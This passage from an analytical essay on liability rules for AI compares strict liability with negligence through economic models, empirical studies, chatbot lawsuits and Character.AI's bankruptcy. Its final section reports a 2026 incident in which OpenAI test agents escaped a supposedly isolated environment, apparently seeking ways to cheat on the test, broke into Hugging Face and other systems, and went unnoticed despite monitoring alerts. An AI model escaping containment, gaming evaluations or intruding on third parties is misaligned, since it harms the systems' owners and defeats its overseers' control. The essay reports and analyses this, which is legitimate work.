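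American lawyers call the court's comparison the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the tugboat ruling. A precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that the formula still fits AI, but predicts that it will be extremely difficult to tell at trial whether a developer was negligent. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' entry *liability for accidents* (2008) points out that courts can apply the formula correctly only if they can work out the best level of care. To do that, they need to know how each precaution changes the risk.

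A court that demands the wrong amount of testing can make the developer spend too much or too little. If it demanded €5 million of testing, the developer would comply, because the alternative, €2 million of testing plus €4 million of expected damages, would cost €6 million. If it demanded nothing, the developer would spend nothing. Under strict liability, the court only has to know that the agent caused the flood and how much damage the flood did. The developer works out how much testing is worth paying for, and it usually has better information than the court.

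### When valid claims fail

Now suppose the developer pays for only part of the harm it is liable for, because some claimants lose in court and others never sue. The success rate is the share of that harm it pays for.

Under negligence, a careless developer expects to pay €10 million multiplied by the share of valid claims that succeed, and it can avoid this by spending €2 million on testing. It therefore does the testing if more than 20% of valid claims succeed. Under strict liability, testing only lowers the expected payment from €10 million to €4 million, again multiplied by the success rate. The saving exceeds the €2 million spent on testing only if more than a third of valid claims succeed.

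If claims succeed at the same rate under both rules, negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to spend on safety than strict liability does. To match it, strict liability has to help more claims succeed.

| Success rate under negligence | Success rate under strict liability | Spending under negligence | Spending under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 15% | 40% | Nothing | €2 million |
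| 25% | 30% | €2 million | Nothing |
| 25% | 60% | €2 million | €2 million |

How much strict liability raises the success rate of claims depends on why they fail. It helps a great deal if the neighbours know whose agent flooded them but cannot show that anybody was careless. But if an agent breaks into a company's network and nobody can trace it to a developer, strict liability does very little, because the company still has to show who caused the harm.

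If the €100 million were spread over 50,000 people who lost €2,000 each, few of them would sue. The European Commission estimated that claimants in AI cases pay an average of €4,149 more for technical expertise than other claimants. It expected the AI Liability Directive to cut this by about €2,000, which would still have left an extra cost larger than each person's loss. Strict liability would save claimants the cost of an expert on the developer's conduct, but they might still need one to show that the AI system caused the damage. Unless they could sue as a group, the success rate could stay close to zero under either rule.

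A developer can also affect what share of claims succeed. Suppose 40% succeed if it keeps detailed logs and 15% if it does not. If it keeps logs, skipping the testing creates €4 million in expected liability, so it does the testing. Without logs, the expected liability is only €1.5 million, so it saves money by skipping both the logs and the testing. *Acting with AI* argues that, legally, missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A rule that presumes fault when required logs are missing removes the option of saving money this way.

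Courts can also err against careful developers. Suppose judges cannot tell careful from careless developers, and 40% of claims succeed against both. A careful developer then pays €2 million for testing and expects to pay €1.6 million in damages, as it would under strict liability with the same success rate. Testing now saves the developer money only if more than a third of claims succeed, up from 20%. Negligence keeps its stronger incentive for testing only where judges can usually recognise careful development, which is doubtful for a technology whose best practices are still changing.

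### What the withdrawn proposal would have changed

In this model, the AI Liability Directive would have raised the success rate of fault-based claims and left everything else alone.

To win, the neighbours must prove that the developer skipped the testing and that this led the agent to flood them. If they have a 30% chance of proving the first point and, if they do, a 50% chance of proving the second, their chance of winning is 15% and the developer spends nothing on testing. If the presumption of causation raised the second figure to 80%, their chance of winning would be 24% and the developer would do the testing. But if they had only a 15% chance of proving fault, the presumption could not raise their chance of winning above 15%. The draft's other tool, court-ordered disclosure, could have improved their chance of proving fault, but only for high-risk systems.

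The example also shows why causation is hard to prove. Shavell's 1980 paper leaves out legal limits on causation, so in its model a careless injurer pays for every accident. In the example, a careful developer's agent still causes floods at a rate of 4%, compared with 10% for a careless developer's agent. So four in ten of the floods caused by a careless developer's agent would have happened anyway. If nothing distinguishes one flood from another, the chance that carelessness caused a particular flood is 60%.

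An Irish court could accept that as proof and make the developer pay for every flood. A court that requires near certainty could reject every claim, leaving the developer no reason to do the testing. The draft directive would have required the stricter court to presume the link. If fault were always proved and the developer could disprove the link in each of the four floods that would have happened anyway, it would still expect to pay €6 million, three times the cost of the testing. The proposal would therefore have changed incentives most in countries that demand the strongest proof.

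The Commission expected easier proof to give firms an effective incentive to prevent harm, even those further up the chain, such as suppliers of training data. But its own estimates suggest a modest average effect. It assumed that the proof rules would raise the liability premiums attributable to AI by 15%. If that meant claims became 15% more likely to succeed, the developer would change its mind only when the success rate had already been above 17.4%. The Commission's euro figures imply a larger effect, because the increase it predicted is about half of the AI-related premiums it counted (between €10.57 million and €32.21 million). If the success rate also rose by half, a starting rate above 13.3% would be enough.

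However, premiums are a poor guide to the hardest cases. They average claims that were always easy to prove with claims that were previously hopeless, and the incentive to take care may have grown much more where claims were previously hopeless.

### When the developer cannot pay

A company with €10 million in assets loses the same amount whether it owes €10 million or €100 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as equal to its assets. In the paper's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because the company can lose at most $100 million.

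In the pump example, a careless developer expects to lose 10% of its assets. Under negligence, it can avoid this loss by spending €2 million on testing, which is worthwhile if it has more than €20 million. Under strict liability, the same testing only reduces the expected loss to 4% of its assets, so it is worthwhile only if the developer has more than about €33 million. A start-up with €25 million would do the testing under negligence but not under strict liability.

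That ranking depends partly on whether care uses up the firm's money. Shavell's 1986 paper assumes that it does not. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence, because a firm that goes bankrupt after an accident would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so part of that spending is free to it. The effect is small in the pump example, where the asset threshold falls from €33.3 million to €32 million under strict liability and stays at €20 million under negligence.

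The leading developers are far above these thresholds, but they could cause larger losses. Suppose a company has €50 billion in assets, and a disaster would cost €1 trillion. A €100 million precaution cuts the probability of disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%, which saves society an expected €500 million. Without the precaution, the company expects to lose 0.1% of its assets, or €50 million. That is less than the precaution costs, so the company skips it under both rules.

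In this model, a developer that pays in 25% of cases has the same incentive to spend on safety as one whose assets are worth 25% of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate injurers who escape liability from injurers who cannot pay, and the distinction matters for the remedy. If one claim in four succeeds, courts could in theory quadruple the damages, though most EU countries would not allow this. Higher damages make no difference to a firm that is already bankrupt.

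The effects of limited assets and unsuccessful claims also compound. A developer with €50 million in assets and a 50% chance of losing a claim behaves as if it had only €25 million at stake.

Besides compulsory insurance, Shavell considered several other remedies, including letting only firms with a minimum level of assets engage in the activity. The drawback is that this excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not the actual harm. For example, a start-up with €30 million could easily set aside €4 million for the remaining flood risk, but a €100 million requirement would exclude it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, weighed this drawback against the improvement in firms' decisions and their efforts to reduce risk.

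Another remedy is to extend liability to a richer party that can influence the firm, such as a parent company. This would matter if a large developer released a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Regulators can also require the testing directly, as the AI Act does for some systems, which makes the developer's wealth matter less. But Shavell pointed out that regulation gives firms too much reason to engage in the activity, because a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

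### Whether to release the agent at all

That remaining harm is also the main weakness of negligence. Suppose the developer would earn €5 million from the pump agent before safety costs. Testing costs €2 million, and the tested agent still causes €4 million of expected harm, so releasing it leaves society €1 million worse off.

Under negligence, a careful developer still releases the agent, because the developer earns €3 million and the neighbours bear the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose €1 million, so it keeps the agent off the market.

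Economists call this decision the choice of activity level, meaning whether people do something risky and how much of it they do. In Shavell's driving example, a careful driver who never has to pay for accidents may go out on a whim, although every trip puts pedestrians at risk. If taxi drivers do not pay for the accidents that happen despite their care, fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

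For an AI developer, the activity level includes the number of customers it serves. Suppose it sells the pump agent to 40 plants that add equally to the risk, so that each accounts for €100,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, competition would lead developers to include this sum in the price, so a plant that gained only €50,000 from using the agent would not buy it, whereas under negligence it would.

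Courts could in principle treat a release as careless if the agent did more harm than good. Shavell doubted that they could judge how many miles a person should drive, or how much an industry should produce. Deciding how many companies should use an AI agent would be just as hard. He showed that courts could partly compensate by demanding more care than would otherwise be best. If they required €5 million of testing, a developer that expected to earn €4 million would cancel a release that would have left society €2 million worse off. But a developer that expected to earn €10 million would still release its agent, and the excess testing would reduce society's gain from €4 million to €3 million.

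Even that would not control the number of developers. According to Shavell, the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky's *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* observes that too many firms would enter an industry even if courts limited each firm's output. If ten developers each released an agent that earned €5 million, courts could find all ten careful, and society would still lose €10 million in total.

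Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, criticises American courts for refusing to apply strict liability to dangerous activities in common use. This restriction makes little sense in the model, since an agent that does more harm than good does not become worthwhile when more companies use it.

Strict liability corrects the release decision only if the developer actually pays for the harm. The developer expects to spend €2 million on testing and to pay €4 million multiplied by the share of claims that succeed, so it releases the agent unless at least 75% of claims succeed. If every claim succeeds but the developer can pay only what its assets cover, it withholds the agent only if it has at least €75 million in assets. A start-up with €40 million would do the testing and then release an agent that society would be better off without.

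The result also depends on how much the agent is worth to other people. Suppose its customers gain €2 million beyond what they pay for it. Releasing it would then benefit society by €1 million, but under strict liability the developer would still keep it off the market. Whether strict liability stops the right releases depends on whether the uncompensated benefits exceed the uncompensated harm, and for most AI products nobody has measured either.

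The effect of negligence also depends on who gets hurt. Shavell found that it controls the activity level too when the victims are customers who understand the risk, because they treat the expected harm as part of the price. Restaurant guests who know the risk of food poisoning eat out less often. If they underestimate it, they eat out too much under negligence but not under strict liability, where the restaurant compensates them and the price of a meal includes the risk. Negligence therefore works worst for products whose users trust them too much, and for strangers such as the neighbours, who never agreed to the risk.

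Sometimes the victim's own activity adds to the danger. For example, a company that lets an AI agent make payments decides how many accounts the agent can reach. Shavell proved that no liability rule can make both sides choose the right activity level, because each would have to bear the whole loss. He preferred strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity is more important than controlling the victim's. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for the flooded businesses, which can hardly be expected to move, than for a company that gave an agent its bank details.

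### Precautions that no court examines

Shavell noted that activity levels are a problem under negligence only because courts leave them out of the standard of care. The same problem arises with anything else courts leave out, and his example was a firm's research into safety technology.

Suppose the developer could spend another €1 million on research into why its agents misread sensors, and this would cut the chance of a flood from 4% to 2%. The research would reduce expected harm to society by €2 million. Under negligence, the developer gains nothing from it, because it has already done the required testing and owes nothing if a flood happens. Under strict liability, the research saves it up to €2 million in expected damages, so it does the research if more than half of claims succeed and it has more than about €50 million to pay damages.

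This may be the strongest argument for strict liability in AI, where much of the work that would reduce risk is research that no industry standard requires. If the research becomes public and judges start to expect firms to use it, as with the tugboats' radios, a firm that doesn't can be found negligent. But negligence gives nobody a reason to do the research.

Even under strict liability, developers can still spend too little on safety research, because the research also helps their competitors. If a €3 million project would save each of four developers €2 million in expected damages, it is worth €8 million to them together. No developer would pay for it alone, so they would have to share the cost or rely on public funding.

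Under the revised Product Liability Directive, the incentive to spend on safety depends on how courts apply the defect test. Suppose the pump agent injured people instead of damaging business property. If the court accepted an agent with €2 million of testing as safe enough, the developer would have no reason to do the extra research. If the court treated every agent that floods a building as defective, the developer would face something close to strict liability. Hacker goes further and calls the contrast between the fault-based draft and the supposedly strict product rules "fictional".

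### Rival developers

Shavell's market model assumes many identical firms and no reward for being early, but AI developers often gain customers by releasing a product before their rivals. Suppose a developer skips the testing, reaches the market sooner and takes €5 million of business from a competitor. Society gains nothing from this if customers get much the same service either way.

Under strict liability, skipping the testing now saves €2 million and earns €5 million for being early, while expected damages rise by €6 million. The developer and its competitor both skip it, although both would be better off if both did the testing. Under negligence, skipping it raises expected damages by €10 million, so both do the testing. With accurate courts, developers in this example stop testing under strict liability once the reward for being early exceeds €4 million, and under negligence once it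 exceeds €8 million.

This advantage of negligence depends on courts recognising carelessness. If only half of claims succeeded, a developer that skipped the testing would expect to pay €5 million in damages and gain €7 million, so negligence would also fail to make testing worthwhile.

The newer *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competition among the businesses that buy AI rather than among its developers. One company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents such as bad legal advice cost the firms money, and more training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns.

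Tsoy found that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each firm's gain from that spending is business taken from rivals. But competition also cuts their profits. Adding competitors reduces each firm's safety spending, and stronger competition can lower the overall level of safety.

The provider may spend too little on safety. Safety work that costs €4 million and saves the firms €6 million is worth doing, but the provider loses €1 million on it if it can recover only half of the savings through access fees. This problem shrinks as the number of customers grows, because the same work then helps more firms.

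Tsoy finds that safety spending does not change if lawmakers move part of the existing liability from customer firms to the developer. The developer raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay, so everyone's profits stay the same. On this view, the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on contracts that pass liability to customers would not stop developers from charging customers for the risk in advance.

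Adding new liability changes safety spending, and can either raise or lower it. Each accident becomes more expensive for the developer, which increases safety spending, but the product also becomes less profitable, which weakens the reason to invest in it. The first effect is larger if more training can prevent most of the accidents.

In Tsoy's model, safer AI models are cheaper to use, so firms sell more of their services. This higher activity level leads to more of the accidents that no amount of training prevents. The best level of safety spending can therefore be lower when harm to consumers is counted than when it is ignored.

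Regulators can also set a minimum safety level. Tsoy found that a minimum never reduces safety spending, but one that is too strict may drive the provider out of the market. In a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, however, weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues making simpler assumptions about costs and not directly modeling bargaining or competition between firms.

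Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and assumes that enforcement is perfect. It also assumes that every firm can pay the damages it owes, which matters for the claim that it makes no difference who is liable. Suppose the plant that uses the pump agent is strictly liable for the flood and has €10 million in assets. Testing by the developer would cost €2 million but cut the plant's expected loss by only €600,000, from €1 million to €400,000, so the plant would not pay for it. If a developer with €1 billion in assets were liable instead, the testing would cut its expected loss by €6 million, so it would pay for the testing.

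*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) gives a different reason for putting more liability on developers. As AI systems become more autonomous, the businesses using them can do less to prevent harm and know less than the developer about what might go wrong. If a plant is liable but cannot change how an AI agent controls its pumps, its only real precaution is to stop using the agent.

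## What liability has done to safety and innovation in practice

In the pump example, a developer's safety spending depends on how many claims succeed and how much the developer can pay. Nobody has measured either for AI companies. The best evidence comes from older risks. Most of it compares more liability with less, while much of the European debate is about strict liability versus negligence.

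### Deaths at work and on the road

American employers have paid for injuries at work regardless of fault since the early twentieth century, under state workers' compensation laws. These laws limit benefits, and the worker normally gives up the right to sue. *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work and related death rates to the level of benefits. It estimated that death rates would be more than 20% higher without the system. Higher benefits might make workers less careful, but the higher insurance premiums gave employers an incentive to improve safety that outweighed this effect.

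Every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so Moore and Viscusi had to extrapolate from more and less generous no-fault benefits to no benefits at all, which doesn't show how workers' compensation compares with negligence liability. The 1910s allow that comparison, because one state after another replaced negligence claims with workers' compensation. The economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell after the switch, while Price Fishback found that deaths in coal mines rose. Fishback argued that because miners worked out of sight of their bosses, owners found it cheaper to compensate them for accidents than to supervise them.

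Strict liability therefore seems to have worked best where the party that paid could control the danger. A developer that runs its own model for customers is more like the factory owner, while one that publishes its model's weights is closer to the mine owner because it cannot see what users do. Both kinds of employer at least knew who had been hurt and where, but AI developers often do not.

In American car insurance, "no-fault" means something different. Under these laws, people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only in limited cases, so drivers face less liability. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, when many states adopted such laws. They estimated that the reduction in liability raised road deaths by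 about 6%. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%.

The study examines the effect of reducing ordinary negligence claims, so it doesn't help in choosing between negligence and strict liability. It does suggest that liability affects behaviour even when careless people also risk their own lives. An AI developer doesn't run that risk, so the prospect of paying damages may matter more to it, although it could also lose customers.

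Cohen and Dehejia also found that wider insurance cover led to more traffic deaths, which supports the insurers' warning that compulsory AI cover could make firms careless. But an insurer can test an AI model before setting a price, which it cannot do with every driver.

### Old aircraft and their pilots

Before 1994, people injured in small aircraft could sue the manufacturer over planes built decades earlier. That year Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to study what happens when users can no longer sue. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, deliberately including many that had been in accidents and correcting for this in their calculations.

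They estimated that the accident rate fell by about 11% once an aircraft was no longer covered by liability, from roughly 0.74% to 0.66% a year. This would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. A separate test of only the planes that turned 18 after the law passed gave almost the same figure. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had acted in 1987. The final version of the study put the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

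Pilots and owners retired old planes sooner, flew much less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans.

This study is the best evidence for the objection that strict developer liability would make users careless, but it measures only what users did. The manufacturers had designed the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to make them safer, whereas AI developers can change a model after release. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful, since they are on board. A company whose AI agent floods the neighbours does not face that danger, so it would need some liability of its own. The study therefore supports keeping careless deployers liable more than it supports exempting developers.

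Nelson and Drews (2008) studied the same industry in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* and also concluded that liability had made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, which left people flying older ones, and estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

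Recession and high interest rates also hurt aircraft sales in the early 1980s, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall. Ageing products are less of a concern for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. The homebuilt planes are a more worrying parallel, because if liability made hosted models expensive, some customers would switch to free ones that nobody maintains or insures.

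### Research and new products

In 1993 W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study of liability and innovation. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that firms with higher liability costs spent a larger share of their sales on research. At the average level of costs, liability raised this share by about 15%. At very high levels, it reduced the share. The study covers only one period, and other differences between the firms may explain part of the result.

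Liability can discourage innovation when it falls on a supplier. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied American medical implants after Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had the money to pay damages. Fearing similar lawsuits, other suppliers of polymers and silicone stopped selling to implant makers.

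Galasso and Luo studied all American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995, except those for jaw and breast implants, the subject of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers abroad. DuPont's own polymer research did not decline.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants from liability, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of fewer failed implants.

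They name AI as a field where the same thing could happen, and the resemblance is close. A few large companies sell general-purpose models to many small firms, some of which could not pay for a serious accident. If a medical start-up accounts for 0.1% of a developer's revenue but a large share of its legal risk, the developer may stop selling to it. Kahn's warning that developers would stop supplying hospitals and take over their business is speculation, but the implant study gives some support to the claim that they would stop supplying them.

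The 1998 exemption is harder to copy for AI. DuPont sold a raw material and had no say in the design of the jaw implants made from it. The developer of a language model determines much of what the finished product does, so a similar exemption would remove the liability incentive from the company best able to prevent many errors.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 to measure what happens when patients sue the producer itself. During a mass lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category as the product at issue. Other firms in that category cut back about half as much. Neither group slowed in other categories, and new applications recovered soon after the case ended.

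Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the reported problems for devices that firms introduced during and after litigation. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those devices were safer, because Galasso and Luo did not know how often each device was used. Firms filed more safety patents during the lawsuits and returned to their earlier level afterwards.

Some of the delay had nothing to do with making products safer. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the claimant may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. The revised Product Liability Directive reduces this problem, because under it a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Software companies could also hardly wait seven years to redesign a product.

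All three innovation studies compare more exposure to liability with less. None of them isolates the effect of removing the need to prove fault.

### What the chatbot companies changed, and when

The closest thing to a test of liability's effects on AI itself is a series of American lawsuits over chatbots and children. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families followed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

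| Date | Lawsuits, politicians and regulators | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to mental health help |
| December 2024 | More families sue; Texas opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | US senators question Character.AI and other companion apps | |
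| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to chatbot companies; the Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI describes plans for parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies; three more suits against Character.AI | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI announces that it will block under-18s from open-ended chats |
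| January 2026 | Character.AI agrees to settle five cases, including Garcia's | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages |

The first changes followed the lawsuits most closely. Character.AI announced its pop-ups on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI published its plans on the day the Raines did. Both announcements came before the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, so the inquiry cannot have caused them. But newspapers ran long articles about both families at the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether the companies feared damages or bad publicity. The companies had probably also prepared some of the measures earlier, since parental controls take more than a day to design.

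Character.AI's most expensive step, ending conversations with minors, came a year after the first lawsuit. By then the company also faced the attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and new state legislation. When it announced the block, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. This doesn't rule out the lawsuit as a cause, because a defendant has good reason not to cite a lawsuit when doing so could look like an admission.

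In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks Meta announced that it was retraining them, though no family had brought a comparable lawsuit. Press coverage and political pressure were evidently enough to produce a quick change. Most plausibly, the lawsuits set off the first changes at Character.AI and OpenAI, largely by making the deaths public, and regulators had more to do with the block on minors.

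This history gives no reason to prefer strict liability to negligence. Garcia's complaint relied on both, and Character.AI settled before trial. Lawyers are still suing OpenAI for negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents claimants, announced three such suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. It is also unclear how much the safeguards have helped, because neither company publishes figures that would let anyone compare the rate of harm before and after.

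### A defendant that ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, under the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it looks for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

Character.AI's finances suggest that its bankruptcy resulted mainly from operating losses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By Koebler's account of the filings in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), legal costs contributed, but the business was unsustainable even without them. The case is therefore poor evidence that liability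 destroys AI companies.

The Character.AI case is better evidence of the judgment-proof problem. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that money went to investors. Garcia sued two months later. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report, puts the company's remaining assets between $50 million and $100 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence, and the winning bidder offered $24.7 million for the app and the business, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The total of $44.7 million is to be shared among more than 200 potential creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which joined the settlement, so having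 a richer defendant mattered.

Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually acquire the assets free of earlier claims. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, and the company had a buyer a month later. Few damages claims are resolved that quickly. State attorneys general have tried to make up for this, and in October they told the court that any sale had to deal with child safety, age checks and privacy (notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had any right to the data behind its models.

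### What companies tell investors

Large technology companies mention AI liability in general terms in their securities filings. In its 2023 annual report, Microsoft warned that failures of its AI systems could expose it to legal liability, including under laws then proposed in the EU. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has given similar warnings, as has Anthropic.

These statements show that company lawyers have thought about the risk, but they are weak evidence that liability has affected safety. American law requires listed companies to disclose major risks, and a broad warning helps them if shareholders later sue. A filing would be more informative if it gave the amount set aside for AI claims or named a product the company had delayed because of them.

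### Does liability slow the use of AI?

In making the case for the AI Liability Directive, the Commission argued partly that unclear liability holds back AI adoption. But its 2020 survey recorded what firms regarded as obstacles, not what they did, and its other estimates came from assumptions and simulation. None of this work compared adoption before and after a change in liability law.

Firms have meanwhile adopted AI quickly under the rules that the Commission considered too uncertain. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. (The 2020 survey found that 42% of firms already used AI, but it counted AI use more broadly.) Adoption might have risen faster with clearer rules, but uncertainty did not prevent it from more than doubling.

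Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give applicants specific reasons for refusing them credit, and applicants can sue over violations. O'Shaughnessy (2023) found in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that these rules made lenders cautious about opaque models. Some may have preferred models that are easier to interpret, and suppliers began to sell tools designed to comply with the rules. The US consumer finance regulator suggested that uncertainty about the rules might be slowing the use of AI in lending.

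O'Shaughnessy relied on documents and interviews and did not measure how much adoption the rules prevented. But the example suggests that a legal duty can change the kind of AI that firms buy, as well as the amount. A rejected borrower may be better off with a simpler model that the bank can explain.

### What data would settle it

Researchers would need to know how often AI systems cause harm relative to how much people use them. A company with ten times as many teenage users will see more crises even if its chatbot is safer. Regulators could ask developers for the number of serious incidents and the hours of use.

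Regulators would also have to publish the incident reports they collect. Between 1999 and 2019 the US medical device regulator kept some reports out of its public database, and Galasso and Luo used this to show that public reports make lawsuits more likely. Under the AI Act, firms must report serious incidents to the authorities, but that does not guarantee that victims or researchers will see the reports. According to Kahn, the White House ordered leading AI companies in October 2026 to disclose known incidents involving rogue agents. This could be a start if the government releases what it learns.

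The revised Product Liability Directive will provide a natural experiment from 9 December 2026. It covers bodily injury but not purely financial loss, so researchers could compare a developer's spending on preventing each kind of harm before and after that date. If spending on physical safety grew faster, liability would be a likely reason, though the AI Act's product rules could also contribute. Comparing countries would be less useful, because developers tend to sell the same model everywhere. A country that was late to transpose the directive, such as Austria, would benefit from safeguards that a developer had added because of German law.

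Even this experiment would measure only the effect of more liability. To compare strict liability with negligence, researchers would need one jurisdiction to adopt strict liability for a type of AI harm while a similar one kept negligence, and access to developers' safety budgets in both. An American state that passed the Future of Life Institute's bill would not be enough, because the law would apply only after a catastrophe, and catastrophes should be too rare to compare. Driverless delivery robots would make a better test because they are already on the streets, their accidents are mostly minor and frequent enough to compare, and each city or state can record the miles they travel.

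## The 2026 OpenAI agent intrusions tested against each rule

In 2022 the Commission had to illustrate its proposal with an imaginary accident, the cleaning robot and the stroller. A real case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents could just as easily have attacked a company in the EU, and its chances of compensation would have depended heavily on which rule applied.

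### The intrusions

During an internal OpenAI test of its models' cybersecurity skills, some of the agents escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, reports that the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI described as "even more capable". The agents were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, says there were about 700 of them and that the test often set impossible tasks.

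The agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and a user's account on another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI was slow to react. Its technical report, published on 26 August, records that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June and that the company missed several warning signs before the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports. Hugging Face made this public about a week before OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. In August several US states complained in a letter, the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was secure.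 The letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the hacking for a week.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made demands of OpenAI but did not sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, he wanted OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million.

### Under the withdrawn proposal

Suppose the agents had instead broken into a hosting company in Lyon, costing it €2 million in investigators, repairs and lost working time, and had also entered a student's private account with another service. Courts will never apply the withdrawn proposal and cannot yet have applied the new product liability rules, so the answers below are inferences from the legal texts, except where commentators have addressed the point.

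The company almost certainly could not have obtained a disclosure order under Article 3 of the proposal, which allowed such orders only for high-risk systems. A hacking test in a developer's laboratory is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The company could still have asked a French judge to secure evidence under French law, as it can today.

The second question is whether the court would have presumed that OpenAI's carelessness led to the break-in. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the claimant would find that link excessively difficult to prove. OpenAI has practically conceded the link. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company thinks it could have stopped the intrusion by acting sooner, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the Lyon company did not need the presumption.

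If OpenAI had published nothing, the company that was attacked would have had a much better argument for the presumption, because outsiders can hardly reconstruct what hundreds of autonomous agents did and why. But it would first have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault, and the evidence for that was in OpenAI's files.

### Under the product rules

The revised Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help the company even if the break-in happened after 9 December 2026.

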